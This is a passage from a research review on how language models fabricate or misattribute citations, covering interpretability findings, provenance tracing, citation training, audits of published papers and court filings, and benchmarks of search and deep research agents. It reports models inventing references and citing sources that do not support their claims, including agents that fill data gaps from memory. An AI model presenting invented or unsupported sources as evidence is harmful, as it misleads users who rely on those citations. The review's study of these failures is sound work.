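Chen and colleagues also found that the first two references in a list were the most reliable, with errors rising sharply at the third and then levelling off. They suggest that models use up their best-remembered papers early. If those are the most cited papers, the later ones would be just as hard to recall at the top of the list. The experiment did not test whether position itself affects accuracy, for example by asking for the same papers in a different order.

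Errors can also carry over from earlier in a conversation. Fan and colleagues measured this on the research questions in HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations. The share of incorrect references from the first answer that reappeared later ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Opus 4.5 to 20% for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. Once a false reference is in the conversation, it is part of the input from which the model predicts its next answer.

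To find where errors arise inside a model, Chen and colleagues examined neurons, units that each output a number, in Qwen2.5-32B. The model has about 1.77 million neurons of the kind they studied. They selected those whose activity was consistently associated with errors in one field of a reference: 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. Then they changed the activity of each group while the model wrote new references.

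Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%. Author accuracy fell to zero, since an invented title has no correct authors. Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same treatment barely changed DOI accuracy (54.6% to 55.2%) and slightly lowered accuracy for years and venues.

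The abstract's statement that suppression "improves performance across fields" is therefore too strong. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. The amplification results are better evidence that these neurons affect citation errors, but they do not show that a developer could fix citations by switching these neurons off.

### Familiar names and missing facts

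Assistants decline some questions, so something must separate those from the ones they answer wrongly. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for it inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affect one another.

One group of features promotes answers such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". These "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, but features that respond to well-known people and topics suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-name features were active and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model declined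 to answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-name features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

The same mechanism can fail on citations. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper. The known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by him. Recognising his name had apparently switched off the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper he wrote.

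The experiments support the explanation for these prompts, but much of the mechanism remains unknown. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than naturally occurring activity. The Karpathy case is also a single example from an older model.

Fan and colleagues found a related pattern in the answers of newer models. They wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they compared obscure real items with invented ones, using the same question templates. For example, they asked for the DOI of a real paper on blood-plasma donors, cited six times, and asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which does not exist.

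Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure paper has enough of one to prompt the model to guess. They did not look inside the models or search their training data, but this explanation fits the Karpathy example. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned before answering, especially on the obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

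The finding matters for benchmarks that test whether models decline to answer questions about things that do not exist, as part of HalluLens does. A model could pass by declining questions about an invented bookshop and still make up details about a little-known paper. People looking for references usually ask about real subjects, so questions about obscure real items are a closer test of the risk they face.

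### Matching an answer to its training text

If the weights hold no record of sources, a separate system might reconstruct one. OLMoTrace finds exact matches between a model's answer and its training data. It is fast because Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

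The system first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It then keeps those made of the least probable combinations of words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the question and answer. Across 98 conversations, GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Many of the documents were therefore only loosely related to the answer.

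This method would probably find the pieces of a blended reference. The surnames, the start of the title and the journal could each match a different document, and it would be a useful warning if no document matched the whole title. But the method requires access to the full training data.

Exact matching also fails when the model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, but much worse on snippets longer than 15. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Paraphrased prose should cause similar problems, though the test covered only code.

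*Influence functions*, like Chang and colleagues' TrackStar, estimate a training text's effect on an output from shifts in the model's weights rather than from matching words. This comes closer to what we mean by the origin of an answer, but it takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues consider it intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens. TrackStar worked on a training set about one twenty-ninth the size of the one OLMoTrace searches. And if thousands of texts each made a false reference slightly more likely, ranking them would not produce a source to cite.

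### Training models to cite their training documents

Another approach is to attach a label to each document before training, so that the model learns the label along with the facts. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with 100,000 artificial documents, each containing facts about two to four fictitious people. Each label combined the first letters of those people's surnames. A model might learn from the document "bro-goo-aus-joh" that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. When asked where she works, it would then have to give both the employer and the label.

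Researchers trained a model on a set of documents, gave it practice questions about some of them, and tested it with questions about the rest. The model achieved what they call "reasonable attribution" if the training data presented the same facts in several arrangements. When the source label appeared only at the end of each document, the model's attribution did not carry over to new questions. But the documents consisted of simple template sentences, which makes the task much easier than citing the web.

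In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real documents from Wikipedia, the web and the preprint server arXiv, plus invented articles that no model could have seen. They used each document's title as its label. In *passive indexing*, they added the title to the text. In *active indexing*, they also generated questions and answers that restated the facts in different ways and trained the model to go from title to fact and from fact to title.

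For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, switching from passive to active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6% on questions about scientific papers, from 2.4% to 24.4% on the invented articles, and from 24.1% to 30.9% on Wikipedia questions. Precision is the share of citations that name the expected document, so a citation to another paper that also supports the answer counts as wrong. The gain on Wikipedia questions was smaller partly because Wikipedia titles are often just the subject's name and are easy to guess.

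Repeating the same documents more often did not help the model cite them. In a separate experiment on the invented articles, with extra repetition the model could supply the title for 74.6% of full documents, up from 27.0%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 54.2% on the latter task. Evidently, a model can memorise which title goes with a text without being able to cite that text for a fact stated in other words.

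Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers but never cited the expected paper. The comparison favours the trained models because Huang and colleagues restricted those models' citations to titles in the collection and could not do so for GPT-4.1. Under this restriction, a model cannot invent a source, but it can still cite the wrong one. Precision was 32.6%, so about two citations in three did not name the expected paper.

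Active indexing would also take much more training for a large model. The original collection had 390 million tokens, and the added practice material had 2.75 billion, about seven times as many. At the same ratio, OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would require more than 30 trillion tokens of practice material. Even then, a correct title would not show where the model learned a widely repeated fact, because it could have learned it from any of a thousand other pages.

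Huang and colleagues also compared these recalled citations with citations to documents that a search system had retrieved. The retrieved citations did better than the recalled ones when the search results were good, but worse when the results were poor.

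## How often do cited sources not exist?

Tests of language models measure how often the models invent sources, while audits of published papers measure how many invented sources got past authors, reviewers and editors. The first rate can be a hundred times the second, so neither is a reliable estimate of the other.

### Web addresses that lead nowhere

Some of the web addresses that systems with web search give in their answers don't work, even though these systems could copy the address of each page they find. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The systems were two deep research agents and eight models with web search.

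A link can be dead because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. To separate the two cases, Rao and colleagues first requested each address. They called it "non-resolving" if the server returned an error or did not respond, unless the server had refused access, since many sites block automated visitors. Then they looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the address "stale" if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and "hallucinated" if it had none.

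The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The first and last rows also have the lowest and highest hallucination rates of the ten systems. The abstract reports 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number apparently covers all the systems in DRBench, including 13 that the analysis leaves out.

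Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of the web addresses they supplied, compared with 4.8% for models with search. The agents' average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 11,309 of the two agents' 15,430 addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with search, so the data show a problem with one agent from 2025, not with deep research in general.

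Rao and colleagues also describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful. The Wayback Machine does not cover the whole web, so they count a real page as hallucinated if it disappeared before anyone archived it. They concede this in a footnote but argue that other errors, such as the exception for servers that refuse access, lead to a larger undercount. However, when they opened a sample of such pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so the exception can hide very few invented sources.

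The same check found that about half of the addresses that had produced connection errors also belonged to working sites. The main study treats connection errors as non-resolving, so if the archive had no copy of such a page, the study would call its address hallucinated even though a reader could open it. Some websites return an ordinary page for any address, so the study can also miss invented ones. A manual check of the addresses labelled "hallucinated" would be needed to determine which errors are larger. Until then, 3% to 13% is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

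A second experiment put 2,177 questions written by experts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with web search. Of 168,021 addresses, 8.2% were non-resolving, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures say less about invention, because Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the lists of sources that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. A dead address in such a list probably comes from an outdated search index. (When they let the models test links before answering, the non-resolving share fell below 1%.)

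### References recalled without search

Models invent far more references when they have to cite from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four research indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference.

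That average includes small and old models. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The passages may also have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 were published with a fabricated reference, and there may be no real paper that fits them well. The models seldom repeated the published fakes and usually made up new ones.

Fabrication rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined. A user of Opus 4.8 would therefore see fewer fabricated references than a user of Sonnet 4.5, but each reference would be more likely to be fabricated. *GhostCite* (2026) found a similarly wide range across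 13 models, from 14% invalid references for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

The newest models did far better on a different kind of source, sections of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions based on Thai court cases and checked every section they cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. At the other extreme, 53.0% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model from Nvidia, did not exist.

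Part of the difference from the biomedical test must be due to the kind of source. A country has a limited number of laws with numbered sections, so even a wrong number often belongs to a real section. Both tests included Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. It invented 19.2% of its Thai citations in a setting where it could have searched but never did. In the biomedical test, only 0.9% of its responses named a real paper with a working identifier. No frontier model was included in both tests, so we can't tell how much of the frontier models' improvement would carry over to scientific papers.

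A model can cite a source that exists but is the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using a score from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Almost all the proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 when they answered from memory. In the biomedical test, only 14.9% of responses named a real paper and got all its details right. Search helps models get the details right, but they still make mistakes. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave three models with web search the title and authors for each of 931 real papers and asked for full references. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

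The share of references that are fake also doesn't show how many fake references a user will see. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer open models on mathematics problems, without internet access. The fake share rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek but fell from 22.2% to 14.7% for the largest Qwen models. The number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs because the newer models cite much more. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that this is because developers now train models to search and cite, and the models keep citing when they have no search tool.

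### Invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three archives mainly hold preprints, papers posted before peer review, and PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles.

They searched for each title in two large research indexes. For titles without a match, they used a language model to discard references to non-academic material and correct badly extracted titles, then searched again. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and called those they still couldn't find "unmatched".

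An unmatched reference is not necessarily invented. It may contain a serious typing error or refer to an obscure work that no index covers. Such references existed before ChatGPT, and their share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier share as the normal error rate and attribute the excess to language models. Leaving out the details of their regression, the calculation is

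hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

Suppose that papers posted in one month contain 100,000 references, of which 900 are unmatched, and that the earlier rate would have produced 500. The estimate is then 400 hallucinated references. The subtraction can't identify which 400, because all 900 titles are equally missing from every index. Zhao and colleagues therefore assign every unmatched reference from a given month the same probability of being hallucinated, which here would be 400/900, or 44%. These probabilities are good enough to study trends, but an editor could not use them to accuse an author.

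The estimates for August 2025, the last month of data, were as follows.

| Archive | References checked, 2020–2025 | Hallucinated share | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in all of 2025, assuming that the trends to August continued until December. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample of papers and evidently scaled up the result.

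The method assumes that the normal error rate would have stayed the same without language models. If indexes became slower to add new work, or if authors began to cite more material that indexes omit, the excess would grow for reasons unrelated to AI. But Zhao and colleagues have evidence that language models are responsible for much of it. Rates are higher in research fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (*r* = 0.44), and in individual papers that show more of these signs. The count also misses some fakes, such as real titles with invented authors. It can miss an invented title that several papers have already cited, because the Google Scholar check treats repeated citations as evidence that a work exists.

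Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references among many good ones, where fakes are easy to overlook. arXiv moderators rejected a disproportionate number of papers with hallucinated references, but an estimated 78.8% of such references still reached the site. Peer review also removed few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The sample includes only preprints that a journal accepted, so it doesn't measure how many fakes journals stopped by rejecting papers. The figure is also uncertain because hallucinated references are hard to tell from ordinary errors.

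An earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, did label individual references. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

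Both audits found a steep rise, but their rates differ more than fortyfold. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. The *Lancet* figures for 2025 work out at about one for every 320 papers. As Topaz and colleagues describe it, the *Lancet* audit flagged references with both a non-existent title and an identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper, so it would miss fakes with no identifier. The excess method would include those fakes, but it may also count errors unrelated to AI. The true rate probably lies between the two.

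Labelling references one by one can also produce large errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a fabrication rate of 17% in AI survey papers. A second check, using reference lists taken from the source files of 50 surveys, lowered the estimate to about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

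When a reference comes directly from a model, failure to match it to a real publication is a strong warning, because fabricated references are common in raw model output. In a published paper, an ordinary error is often the likelier explanation. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 (6%) as hallucinated, although the number at the field's main US conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found a much higher proportion among references taken directly from models. In a manual check of 35 that software could not resolve, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained undecided.

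### Court filings and official reports

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for the decisions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case is an early entry in Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

The database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), but large firms have had the same problem. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing.

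Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions for unconfirmed AI use. The total therefore omits fakes that no judge noticed or mentioned. It also counts false quotations and misrepresented real cases, not only non-existent sources. A British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

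The court numbers have started to fall, while the counts for scientific papers rose at least until early 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The newest models' answers about Thai law contain almost no invented laws, which fits that explanation. But lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, and the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

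There is no similar count for government and consultancy reports, only individual incidents. In 2025 *Science* reported on fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health; Trump administration officials played them down. Hale (2026), writing in June for the technology site TechRadar, covered hallucinations in a report about AI from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in government and corporate documents than in science, where indexes and peer review make fakes easier to catch. That seems likely, but their audit covered only scientific papers.

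## Do search and supplied documents make citations support their claims?

Search makes it far more likely that a cited page exists, but the page may still not contain the claim. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University had people check cited answers from the search engines Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (*citation recall*), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied (*citation precision*). An uncited sentence lowers recall but not precision. Those systems are obsolete, but researchers still use both measures, and confusing them makes some newer results look contradictory.

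### The same models with and without search

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, plus 200 programming tasks. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research tools. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers, half of them cited more than 1,000 times and half cited between 5 and 30 times. After the model answers the opening question, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question outside programming includes an instruction to put a citation next to each factual claim.

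Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and picked five claims at random from each answer, because checking everything would have cost too much. This gave at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. An automated judge built on GPT-5-mini searches for the cited source, opens the full text where it can, and selects up to about 1,500 words that bear on the claim. It then judges the reference and the content separately. The *reference* fails if the judge cannot find the source or if any stated detail, such as the year, is wrong. The *content* fails if the source does not fully support the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if either one fails.

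In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA question set covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The reference was correct in every detail, but it did not support the claim, because the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

Two postgraduate students checked the judge by marking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content verdicts. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content verdicts.

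About one in eight of the judge's content verdicts is therefore wrong, or at least disputable. The judge was sometimes too strict. It rejected a reference to a physics article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a claim about the psychologist Carol Dweck's book on learning because the claim included sample classroom questions that are not in the book. In other cases it was too lenient, so the errors partly cancel out. Differences of a few points between models mean little, but the effects of search are mostly much larger.

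The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinated. For programming, it shows the percentage of answers with at least one invented package, function or installation command. GPT-5.2 used extended reasoning.

| Model | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
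| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped both models a great deal on research and medicine, but the small increases for GPT-5.2 on law and Claude on programming could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues did not test open models with search, and they left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned.

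For the research questions, they also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate, which leaves the claims whose cited source is real and correctly described but does not support them.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Reference sound, content fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
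| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

The middle column overstates how much search reduced GPT-5.2's content failures. Under the judge's instructions, a failed reference also counts as a content failure, because nobody can attribute a claim to a source they cannot identify. Fewer bad references therefore mean fewer content failures, even if the model represents its sources no more accurately. GPT-5.2's overall rate fell by 22.7 points with search, and 21.7 of those points came from better references. It still cited real papers that did not support its claims almost as often as it did without search.

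Claude improved in both respects. Among its claims with a sound reference, the share with unsupported content fell from 74% to 24%. GPT-5.2's share fell from 66% to 49%.

Part of this difference may come from what the models cite. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages and that GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers after seeing little more than an abstract or a search excerpt. If so, Claude's better score reflects its choice of sources as well as how accurately it reports them. A researcher might still prefer to be pointed to the original paper.

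Without search, a model can recall that a paper exists but not what is in it. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. Their explanation fits the evidence that models recall the most repeated parts of a reference best.

Results are much better on short questions. GPT-5 with extended reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, which is close to the ceiling because about 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong. Each SimpleQA question needs only a single fact, whereas an answer in HalluHard makes many detailed claims that each need their own evidence.

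### Citations in deep research reports

Deep research agents run many searches for each report, so they might support their claims better than a chat assistant does. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 14 models. The researchers gave each model the same kind of search agent and asked for cited reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench, whose tasks call for long reports, and BrowseComp, whose questions have answers that are hard to find on the web.

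A program split each report into sentences and paired them with their citations. Each pair then went through three checks: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the sentence's facts. A language model did the last two checks. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
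|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Onweller and colleagues call frontier models, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. Nearly all of the models' reports would have satisfied a reader who clicked on a few links to check that they looked relevant.

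The three open models often failed to produce a cited report. Their success rates ranged from 17% to 40%, compared with at least 83% for the others. According to the paper, there were 130 questions, but every success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and several are impossible with 130 questions. Each model may have been tested on only 30 questions. If so, the 51.4% support rate for Pixtral Large, an open model with a 16.7% success rate, comes from five reports.

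Onweller and colleagues also limited how many *tool calls* (actions such as running a search or opening a page) an agent could make. They tried seven limits with two models. The percentage of supported claims fell as the limit rose, but links kept working and pages stayed on topic.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
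| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop given in the abstract, about 42%, is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude lost 28%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model given more passages is more likely to mix up which one contained which fact.

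### Does more searching cause worse citations?

That explanation is plausible, but some of the decline could come from how the program pairs sentences with citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph gives a city's population, infers that the city will need more schools, and ends with a link to the census. The program pairs the census with both sentences, and the second pair fails because the census does not mention schools, even though the citation may have been only for the population. If agents that search more also write longer passages with more inferences, their scores will fall even if they report each source just as accurately. Scoring only the sentences that carry their own citation would show how much the pairing matters.

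The length of the source text could also affect the results. For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They mention no such cut for the support check. If the judge was given the same shortened text for both checks, it would have treated any fact further down the page as missing. HalluHard's judge avoids this problem by selecting the relevant passages from the full text.

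The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often people agreed with it, so it is hard to tell how much its strictness lowered the scores.

Factors other than the number of tool calls also seem to affect the scores. In the main test GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than its score at every limit from 10 calls upward. The starting scores may also be based on very few citations. The paper gives percentages without counts, but 78.6% and 80.0% could be 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5. Claude's steady decline from 10 calls to 50 is more convincing than GPT-5.4's sudden drop between 2 and 10.

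None of these problems easily explains why Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5 Mini under the same rules, although a model that cites a source for every sentence would lose less from the pairing rule than one that cites once per paragraph. The ranking of the models and the gap between relevance and support are probably real, but the exact scores are less reliable. The experiment also does not show that users should ask an agent to search less.

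Other tests found much higher support. In *Verified Misguidance*, 86.9% of one Claude Sonnet model's citations passed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports that retrieved evidence supported between 78.8% and 86.4% of claims on four sets of questions, one with only 34 factual answers. The figure was 66.9% on a fifth set, where answers contained only two or three claims, so a single mismatch in units or the year of the data lowered the score sharply. The second paper's measure is easier to satisfy than a check of individual citations, because support can come from anything the system retrieved rather than one particular cited page.

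The most useful comparison is with another test on DeepResearch Bench. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran AI-Q, an open-source deep research system from Nvidia, on all 50 of the benchmark's English tasks. AI-Q's citation precision was 87.6%, far above any score in Onweller and colleagues' table, but its citation recall was only 64.5%. Most of the citations it gave were good, but more than a third of the claims that needed a citation did not have adequate support. The program in Onweller and colleagues' study counts some uncited sentences as failed citations, so its scores measure something between precision and recall.

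Hirsch and colleagues also compared each claim with the documents the system had saved while searching, so they did not have to download the pages again. A paywall or a later change to a page therefore could not make a supported claim look unsupported.

### How much of each source the model sees

Giving an agent more text per source should help if it works from short excerpts. Chaganti (2026) tested this in July 2026 in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, using a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on a laptop. The 63 tasks came from recent papers on machine learning and language technology. For each paper, the model had to write a cited brief on the paper's question, and the correct sources were the works the paper itself cited.

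Chaganti separately varied how many characters of each source the model was given, from 400 to 1,500, and whether it was given the correct papers or the results of a search of 1,062 documents. The table shows the share of cited claims that an automated checker judged the cited source to support.

| Characters shown per source | Correct papers | Papers found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.7% | 44.6% |
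| 800 | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| 1,200 | 52.4% | 57.2% |
| 1,500 | 58.0% | 58.1% |

Support rose with the amount of text, and most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. With 1,500 characters, support was the same whether or not the model had the correct papers. Support measures only whether a claim matches the source it cites, so a model can score well by describing a marginal paper accurately.

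Search quality affected which papers the model cited. When the model worked from papers found by search, its briefs cited only about 40% of the correct ones, however much text it saw. The correct papers left out were all in the collection, but the search missed more than half of them. Better search would therefore fix a different problem than longer excerpts would.

Chaganti lengthened each source, while Onweller and colleagues let agents collect more sources, which may explain why Chaganti found a benefit and Onweller and colleagues found a decline. Longer excerpts can supply the detail that a claim needs, whereas additional sources give the model more details to confuse. Chaganti also cites earlier work in which full pages led to worse citations than selected excerpts did, so the benefit of longer excerpts probably has a limit. Chaganti's 1,500-character excerpts are only about 250 words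 long, so the experiment provides little evidence about frontier models that read whole documents. Even at that length, about 42% of the cited claims lacked support.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe a related fault in the logs of larger agents. In "surface-level skimming", an agent relies on the short excerpts in search results without opening the pages. They also describe agents filling gaps from parametric knowledge. For example, an agent asked for a table of companies' market shares may find figures for only three companies and supply the others from memory.

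### Where the errors enter

Many deep research systems divide work among several *agents*, each a language model with its own instructions. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied in August 2026, *searchers* condense the pages they find, *researchers* combine those summaries into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a *reporter* that drafts each chapter. A fact may therefore be rewritten three or four times before it reaches the reader, and each rewrite has to preserve its citation.

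Comparing the report with the original pages shows that a citation is bad but not which agent caused the error. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's sentences with the material it received. If the material does not fully support a sentence, the agent has hallucinated. If it does, they remove the uncited parts of the material and check again, because an agent should not rely on uncited notes. Finally, they check that the sentence has citations and that these cover everything it says.

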